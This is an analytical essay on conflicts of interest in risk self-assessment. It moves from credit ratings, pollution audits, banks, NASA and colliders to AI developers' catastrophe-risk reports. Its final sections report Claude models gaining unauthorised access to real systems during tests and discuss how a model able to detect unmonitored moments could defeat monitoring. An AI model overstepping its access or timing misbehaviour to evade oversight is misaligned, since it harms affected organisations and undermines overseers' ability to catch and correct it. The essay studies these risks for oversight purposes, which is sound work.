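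| | Deals with the smallest AAA share in the model (bottom fifth) | Deals with the largest (top fifth) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA share according to the model | 42.6% | 85.3% |
| Average adjustment | +26.8 points | About zero |
| AAA share the agency approved | 69.4% | 85.3% |

The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 43 points to 16. The bias favoured the deals that looked worst, so unlike a constant bias, it did not cancel out when investors compared deals.

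Judgemental adjustments made the CDO ratings worse, although judgement seems to have improved on a model for risky companies. The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The agency also relaxed its standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA. Allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

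*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two parts of a single agency: the division that rated new CDOs and the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The rating division made more favourable assumptions, and the deals given the most favourable treatment were more likely to be downgraded later. Changes in the pools between the two assessments did not explain the gap. Widespread over-optimism about house prices may account for much of the crisis, but it does not explain why two parts of the same agency made different assumptions.

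A second rating gave investors little extra protection. Investors paid more for AAA tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated, yet *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that these defaulted more often than tranches with only one of the two ratings. The agencies also adjusted their results upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

Even so, the ratings ranked securities by risk, although AAA securities were less safe than the grade had implied. PPI, a think tank that defends issuer payment, points out that better-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years. The ranking was enough for an investor choosing between two tranches, but a bank deciding how much capital to hold also needed to know the level of risk.

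### Raters that investors pay

A few agencies still charge investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares one of them, Rapid Ratings, with Moody's, which charges issuers. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to identify firms in danger of default, even after allowing for Moody's preference for stability. Rapid Ratings also ranked firms by risk more accurately.

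An investor-paid agency may improve its rivals' ratings too. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, studied how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones, a small investor-paid agency, began rating the same firms. A CFA Institute digest of the paper (2014) reports that, across 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, which Xia measured with a standard model of the probability of default. Leaving aside share prices and bond markets, S&P seemed to respond only when the Egan-Jones rating was lower than its own, so it was probably not just copying a better-informed rival. The digest also reports that investors reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades once Egan-Jones covered a firm. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information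 Disclosure*, found that managers of the rated firms also volunteered more bad news.

Fitch also added competition, but its effect was very different. Issuers paid Fitch, so it had a reason to give even more generous ratings than its competitors to win the same clients. A rival that gains nothing by pleasing issuers can expose inflated ratings.

However, having investors pay for ratings does not reliably make them better. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Differences between agencies with the same payment model therefore mattered as much as the model itself.

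Investors also have a stake in ratings, since someone who owns a bond gains from a high rating and someone who has bet against it gains from a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which graduate business students played rating analysts. They gave higher ratings when an important client owned the company's securities and lower ones when the client had bet against them, although the bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition, including a claim that it did not know whether its subscribers held such positions. Investors bound by rating rules may also want a risky bond to be rated highly so that they can buy it and collect the higher interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests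 in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

Free-riding, which photocopiers made worse, limits how large subscriber-funded agencies can grow. If Xia is right, Egan-Jones's work benefits everyone who reads S&P's ratings, but only Egan-Jones's subscribers pay for it. An agency that improves the whole market's information can therefore earn too little to survive, which is an argument for funding at least one such agency by means other than subscriptions.

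### Attempts at reform

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to reduce both the conflict of interest and the importance of ratings. It created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC to examine the agencies every year. Section 939A required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness, as CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains.

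Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change for structured debt, in which a board, not the issuer, would choose the rating agency. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the act instead required the SEC to study the proposal and then adopt it unless the SEC determined that an alternative would better serve the public and investors.

The SEC's staff issued its report in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, the staff compared Franken's board with other ways of paying agencies and with changes to Rule 17g-5, which gives agencies the issuer did not hire access to the same data as the agency it hired. The staff did not choose between these options and recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before any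 decision. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 and never adopted the board.

Besides facing powerful opponents, the proposal raised the problem of how the board should assign work. The board could give more work to accurate agencies, but it would have to measure accuracy, which can take many years for a bond that matures in twenty. Random assignment avoids that problem but gives the worst agency as much business as the best.

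The European Union went further in regulating the choice of rater. Rules it adopted in 2013 require issuers of structured debt to hire at least two agencies, and require some issuers to change agencies after four years. Investors can sue an agency that breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence. Rotation gives an agency less reason to please a client, since the client has to leave anyway. The two-agency rule looks weaker because the issuer still chooses and pays both agencies, and Moody's and S&P had both rated the same CDOs AAA.

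Some evidence suggests that official pressure helps. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that greater regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate government ratings to win market share between 2000 and 2016. When the SEC published the results of its 2012 examinations, the head of its ratings office said that oversight was having a positive effect and that agencies had generally responded to its recommendations. But later staff reports still found agencies departing from their own procedures. Commercial pressure has also persisted. In 2022, S&P agreed to pay $20 million after the SEC found that its sales staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage security.

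SEC examiners can check whether an agency follows its methods and keeps its sales staff separate from its analysts. US law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, so a clean examination does not mean that an agency's ratings are accurate. Issuers still pay for their ratings, and the three largest agencies still have at least 95% of the corporate bond rating business.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

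Issuer-paid credit ratings are much more like risk reports by an assessor hired by the developer than like a developer's own risk report. A company that rated its own bonds would have a stronger conflict of interest than any rating agency, but it would also know more about its finances than an agency does. Studies of rating agencies can't show whether the conflict of interest would outweigh the extra knowledge.

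Defaults are also common enough to expose a bad rater. About 1% of the firms in Becker and Milbourn's sample defaulted within three years, which gave them nearly 190 defaults among some 18,700 observations. With no AI catastrophes to count, nobody could repeat that test. Some of the other methods need no catastrophes:

| Study | What it compared ratings with | Use for AI catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
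| Jiang and colleagues | Another agency's rating of the same bond | Possible if two assessors estimate the risk of the same model and one of them changes who pays it |
| Griffin and Tang | The agency's own model, before adjustment | Possible if assessors record a first estimate before they discuss it with the developer |
| Becker and Milbourn | Later defaults and bond yields | Impossible for defaults, though insurance prices might partly replace yields |

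The first two methods can show that payment or pressure changed an estimate, but not whether the change made it more accurate, which is what Jiang and Bonsall disagree about. Bonsall could answer with data on defaults, but an AI assessor accused of flattering a client would have no equivalent data.

A large rating agency has thousands of corporate clients and can risk offending one, whereas an assessor of frontier AI has only a handful. Some AI assessors, including METR, are charities. They have no shareholders who would profit from a flattering estimate, but they also lack the future profits that give a commercial agency a reason to stay accurate. Concern for their reputation with donors and researchers has to keep them accurate instead, and bond markets offer little evidence of how well it can.

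The strongest similarity between credit ratings and AI risk estimates may be the value of private information. If companies revealed more about themselves to agencies they paid, then cutting every tie between AI developers and assessors could make estimates less accurate. Following the example of investor-paid agencies, a second rater paid by someone else could publish estimates of the same risk, which might limit the harm from keeping those ties. But Egan-Jones could work from public accounts, and AI developers publish much less that would help an outsider estimate catastrophe risk.

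No AI risk rating has legal weight comparable to that of a bond rating, which could determine who was allowed to buy a bond and how much capital they had to hold against it. AI assessors are therefore probably under less pressure than rating agencies were before 2008. The pressure would grow if legislators made a model's release depend on an assessor's rating, and such a rule could be hard to undo. SEC officials had doubts about issuer-paid ratings when they wrote them into the 1975 rule, and Congress did not order ratings removed from federal rules until 35 years later.

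## Other industries that estimate their own risk

Researchers who study credit ratings have to wait for an agency to change how it charges, and then debate what other changes at the time might explain the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the pollution regulator ran an experiment instead. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at randomly selected factories, then had the pollution measured again.

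### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

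Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did little good. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, which it had to use. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended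 on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that were still choosing their own auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, and the re-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors rarely invented very clean results. They mostly reported readings just under the limit, which were less likely to attract attention:

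| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying it, so better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement.

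Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations: it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is less certain because it depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

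The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new rules, because every treated plant got randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and re-checks together. The researchers doubt that some of the rules would work alone. For example, if a pool paid the auditor but the plant still chose the auditor, the plant could keep looking for a lenient one. The pollution that auditors reported at the treated plants jumped just when their bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for incentive pay, but that comparison is not randomised. The study therefore supports the whole package, but gives little support to paying AI assessors from a common fund without other changes.

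The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI catastrophe risk. An engineer can take a second water sample ten days after the first, but nobody can remeasure the probability of a catastrophe, so assessors' pay could not depend on how accurately they reported it.

### Banks' own risk models

Banks are a closer match for AI developers than Gujarat's plants, because they make the estimates themselves. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, set a fixed risk weight for each broad class of loan. Its successor, Basel II, let banks use their own models. A bank could then hold less capital against a loan if its model gave the borrower a lower chance of default.

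Large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that lend jointly to one borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that members of the same syndicate gave regulators. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held when the researchers compared a bank with itself at different times, and it was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge. An earlier version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that the gap in estimated default probability could reach one percentage point across a bank's portfolio.

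Comparing banks' risk estimates shows that the banks disagree, but not which of them is right. The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which is some evidence that they were less accurate. These estimates seem to have lost information that a regulator could not restore by correcting for a constant bias.

Comparing banks' estimates with actual defaults provides a more direct test. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks as they moved to the new system and found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the estimates the banks used for regulation. In the published version, Behn and colleagues (2022) report that banks with more to gain under-reported more, and that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

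Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading. They usually report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should exceed the figure two or three times a year. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported levels substantially more often in the next quarter. In the first draft of the study (2014), a fall in capital of one standard deviation led to three times as many of these excess losses. The problem was worst when the whole financial system was under strain. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) points out that the banks' figures were therefore least informative when regulators most needed them.

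Thinly capitalised banks might under-report risk because they have worse staff or take on more unusual risks. Begley and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Under the Basel rules, the incentive to under-report changes sharply at certain points, and banks' behaviour changed at those points too.

Regulators responded in 2017 with an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but it must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with a formula that is the same for every bank. Once the rule is fully in force, the total used to set the bank's capital requirement cannot be less than 72.5% of the formula's result. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must hold capital against $72.5 billion, and lowering its estimate further would not reduce that amount.

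The floor limits the reward for a low estimate without anyone having to prove the estimate wrong, but it does so even for banks whose loans really are that safe. In a short summary of their work, Behn and colleagues go further, favouring simpler, more transparent rules over more complicated modelling. An AI regulator that wanted a floor would first need a standard formula for catastrophe risk, even a crude one, and no formula is close to being generally accepted.

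### Failure odds for the Space Shuttle

Spacecraft accidents are much rarer than loan defaults. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people in the programme how likely a fatal failure was. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, said 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

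A safety officer had already studied the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed *Challenger*, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might get the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that these figures came from unmanned rockets. Because the Shuttle carried people, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

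He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The Marshall engineers worked for NASA and reported to its management, yet their figure was over 300 times higher than management's. Comparing only insiders with outsiders would miss this disagreement. The organisation had a reasonable estimate, but its leaders put forward a different one. If an AI company publishes a single rating, readers can't tell how far its engineers would agree with it.

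The standards also slipped as flights succeeded. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket joints, though the designers had never intended the seals to erode. On one flight the gas eroded a third of a seal's radius, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load, the design has failed. Engine inspectors similarly first treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but later counted only a complete break.

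NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The managers were clearly wrong. However, Feynman interviewed people after the *Challenger* accident, and hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic.

The independent engineer had the least stake in the answer but was not clearly more accurate than the insiders. No Shuttle was lost to a main-engine failure. If the odds of such a loss were 2 in 100 per flight, there was only a 7% chance of none in 135 flights. At the Marshall engineers' odds, the chance was 64%. NASA later improved the engines, so the record can't show who was right in 1986, but it gives no reason to favor the independent estimate.

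*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a retrospective study of the Shuttle programme, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell markedly only after fatal accidents had shown NASA where the main dangers were. This should worry people who hope that AI developers will correct their estimates through experience.

### Safety reports on particle colliders

Particle colliders are the closest case to AI in that the feared disaster would be global and has never happened. Physicists have considered whether collisions could create a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. The laboratories that wanted to run the colliders commissioned the main safety assessments.

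Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started, CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, asked five physicists to review it, four of them from its own theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the collisions presented "no conceivable danger".

Their main argument doesn't depend on trusting them. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth constantly, and some carry more energy than anything in the LHC. By the review's count, they have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth without destroying it. This argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray would throw its products out at great speed, while the LHC could leave them nearly at rest, where they might have time to do harm. The physicists therefore also pointed to the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough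 to stop even fast black holes.

Any competent physicist can check these steps, which is a strong defence against the charge of bias. Earlier reports on a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York show why such checks are needed. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined two papers that used similar evidence to put upper limits on the risk from strangelets. The first version of one paper stated that a limit as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. He understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly on the strength of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again.

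The other paper put the risk over ten years below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN panel behind the paper called multiplying the risk by the population "absurd". The paper also claimed that the limit made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years. If the risk had been at the limit, running it that long would more likely than not have destroyed the Earth.

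An upper limit is the most the risk could be, not an estimate of it, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. He objected that physicists chosen by the laboratories, without training in risk analysis, were deciding how much risk the public should bear. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits in advance and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

Even perfectly disinterested experts can make a mistake, however. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. In their notation, X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

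P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a flawed argument, which the report left out. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic, since one estimate is that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would merit retraction under close scrutiny. Calculations with more steps have more chances to go wrong, and Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the strangelet paper.

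Brookhaven's safety argument for its collider did contain a flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had not survived. Two outsiders, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, which was more reassuring than the one they had started from, so the insiders had not been hiding any danger.

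The weak point in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what figure to use, so a critic can make the total almost as large as they like. The more useful lesson is that a second argument makes an undetected flaw less dangerous if it does not share the first one's assumptions. Ord and colleagues praised the physics behind CERN's black-hole case for having three such layers of argument. They also recommended that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team look for danger while another makes the assessment.

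CERN's public wording was more confident than the physics paper it relied on. According to the legal study *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the paper found no significant risk, but the laboratory's report ruled out any conceivable danger, and a CERN committee described the report as proof. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that one of the report's authors spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰. An estimate that low means very little, because the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it is far larger.

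The possibility of a flawed argument matters much less when the risk estimate is high. A flaw might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%, but it could multiply a one in a billion risk by a thousand. If an AI developer says that its model has a one in 10 million chance of causing a disaster, readers should first ask how likely the argument is to be wrong. That question hardly matters for someone who already puts the risk from AI at 10%, and an error could just as easily make that figure too high as too low.

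### The nuclear regulator's second model

In the United States, the company that runs a nuclear plant produces the main model of its risk, which shows how combinations of failures could damage the reactor core and estimates how often this would happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps its own, simpler models of the plants it oversees. If inspectors find that a backup pump has been broken for months, the commission's staff can calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage and compare their answer with the operator's. The two models are not fully independent, because the staff rely partly on information from the operator, but the staff can still identify which assumption causes a disagreement. Both sides can also use failure records for pumps and valves, which break often enough to provide useful data even though reactor cores rarely melt.

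### How far these cases apply to AI

Auditors in Gujarat, banks and NASA's managers all had reasons to want low figures, and all produced them. In each case, others could show the figures were too low by measuring pollutants in a second sample or counting defaulted loans or failed rockets. The collider physicists had no disasters to count, but they had well-tested theories and billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence. AI developers have no comparable theories or natural record for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

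*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from *Challenger* only in degree, since the Shuttle's engineers also had no large statistical trials and had to rely on judgement. The Shuttle itself had flown only 24 times before the accident, but its engineers could draw on thousands of launches of similar rockets, and AI has no comparable record.

The evidence that having a stake in the result distorts estimates is also much stronger than the evidence that an independent body would get them right. The Gujarat experiment compared two ways of paying outside auditors and never tested the plants' own estimates. The bank studies compared banks' estimates with each other and with actual defaults. At NASA, the best-supported engine estimate came from employees. None of these studies tested whether an independent assessor with full access to a system that had never failed would estimate its risk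 better than its maker. A regulator choosing between independent and developer estimates for AI would most want to know this.

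## What developers say about their own risk

AI developers rarely publish a probability of catastrophe. Critics therefore seldom have a number to check, as they did with NASA managers' estimate of the chance of losing a Shuttle, which later flights showed was wrong. Most developers publish a framework, which sets out in advance the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and a system card for each new model, which reports its results on the company's tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which estimate catastrophe risk in words rather than numbers.

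### From the pilot to the February report

In October 2025, Anthropic began with a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act harmfully of its own accord in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. They found this reassuring but not sufficient, so they also examined each of the main routes to catastrophe separately.

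The exercise led Anthropic to change how it trains models, partly to make their written reasoning easier to monitor. This supports the argument that developers learn about their systems by doing the analysis themselves. But Bowman and colleagues also credit an internal review team and METR, which reviewed several drafts with them, for the changes.

The February 2026 report was the first under Anthropic's new policy, and it covered the whole company instead of one model. Anthropic rated four threats:

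| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that moves too fast for society to manage | Very low |
| Chemical and biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In the report, Anthropic was most concerned with sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 10% to 15%, but it gave no figure for the chance that its models would do this. Suppose its rating of "very low" meant 1%. If the chance of catastrophe was 10% to begin with, sabotage would add 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be about four million expected deaths, by the same multiplication that Kent applied to particle colliders. If "very low" meant one in a million, the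 figure would be about 400, and the rating doesn't indicate which is closer.

### How the August report breaks down misalignment

The August 2026 report makes a more formal argument about misalignment. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into three:

- Known misalignment is any kind that the company already has reason to think exists.
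- Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should normally reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the same three factors (likelihood, harm and the share left unmitigated), but it fills them in with phrases:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
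|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Anthropic bases the first term for known misalignment on recorded cases of its models misbehaving. The harm term is the company's judgement that the misbehaviour it has seen, mostly models going too far to complete a task, is concerning but not catastrophic.

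Anthropic's case against unknown pervasive misalignment relies partly on experiments. Its researchers deliberately trained some models to misbehave broadly, and the misbehaviour was easy to spot. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways to the current ones, showed no such misbehaviour. These findings are about other models, so applying them to Mythos 5 and Model 2 takes judgement. The case against context-dependent misalignment uses weaker versions of the same arguments. It also relies on a belief that current models would fail at least one of the steps needed to cause a catastrophe.

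Anthropic can test its safeguards more directly, for instance by measuring how often its monitoring catches planted misbehaviour. It argues that a model would need many attempts to do catastrophic harm, that some would happen where the company is watching, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. Suppose monitoring covers half of all attempts and catches a fifth of those. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of being caught, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. But a model that could tell when it was unmonitored might make all 20 attempts at those times, and the chance of catching it would be zero.

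Most of the argument therefore depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the company's checks. If they do have them, clean test results and quiet monitoring logs are little evidence of safety. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would then fail too. A single mistake could therefore raise several of the low probabilities that, multiplied together, make the risk look small.

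Anthropic defines misalignment and its varieties, but it doesn't attach numbers to "low", "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, uses "very unlikely" for a chance of at most 10%. One reader of the August report could reasonably take "very unlikely" as 10% and assume that safeguards "somewhat likely" to work leave 40% of the harm. Another could reasonably assume 0.1% and 20%. Their estimates of the risk from pervasive misalignment would differ by a factor of 200.

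### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after AI models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

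The incidents bear directly on whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. The company found the first three only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts. Rep. Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no others. A fourth, from January 2026, was in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is fairly good evidence about this kind of incident, which leaves traces such as web addresses, but much weaker evidence about sabotage by a model that is trying to hide.

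According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. This is sensible because, in the formula from Ord and colleagues, a surprise that casts doubt on an argument raises the total risk even if every step still looks sound.

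"Very low" would also have been wrong for a simpler reason. The three-part calculation leaves out deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic separately rates as "low" risk. thezvi points out that the overall rating could then be no better than "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the ratings had been numbers, anyone checking the sum would have noticed this at once.

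Ratings such as "very low" also hide gradual change. A rating might stay the same even if the risk tripled, and it could change because of a small shift in the developer's confidence. In April 2026, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In one version of the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is very low". In another version, it wrote "remains that risk is low" and left the rest of the passage the same.

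### Disclosures against the company's interest

The August report's most damaging disclosure concerns Anthropic's filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time.

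Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said that finding it made it more likely that other, unknown gaps exist.

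Anthropic had published its February report while the filters were still off for contractors. It has since corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered the contractor platforms at all. Estimating the listed risks more carefully would not have caught this omission. The August report also describes contractors who exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

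A company that wanted only to look safe would have withheld most of this, and The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The disclosures are good evidence that self-assessment can be candid, but they are also evidence that a "very low" rating can be wrong for months, even when the people giving it know the system best.

Readers still can't tell what Anthropic left out. The company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. In a 24-minute review, the model found the misalignment section largely faithful, but one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, when the company could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic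 accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without acting on them. Mythos 5 had a conflict of interest, since it was one of the models under assessment, but its review is still useful because it had access to material that wasn't public.

### Thresholds instead of estimates

Other developers mostly report whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated "Critical" could open new routes. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High for biology as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that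 the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The High rating indicated which safeguards OpenAI would apply, but not how likely OpenAI thought an attack was.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers, with lower alert thresholds that prompt closer testing. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would uniquely enable a particular catastrophe. This came closer to describing risk, but the framework used the categories "moderate", "high" and "critical" rather than probabilities.

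The framework xAI published in August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and to lie less than half the time on an honesty test. These are failure rates on tests, and converting them into a risk estimate would also require estimating who makes such requests and what they could do with the answers. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The laboratory tested models from several developers and placed none in the red zone.

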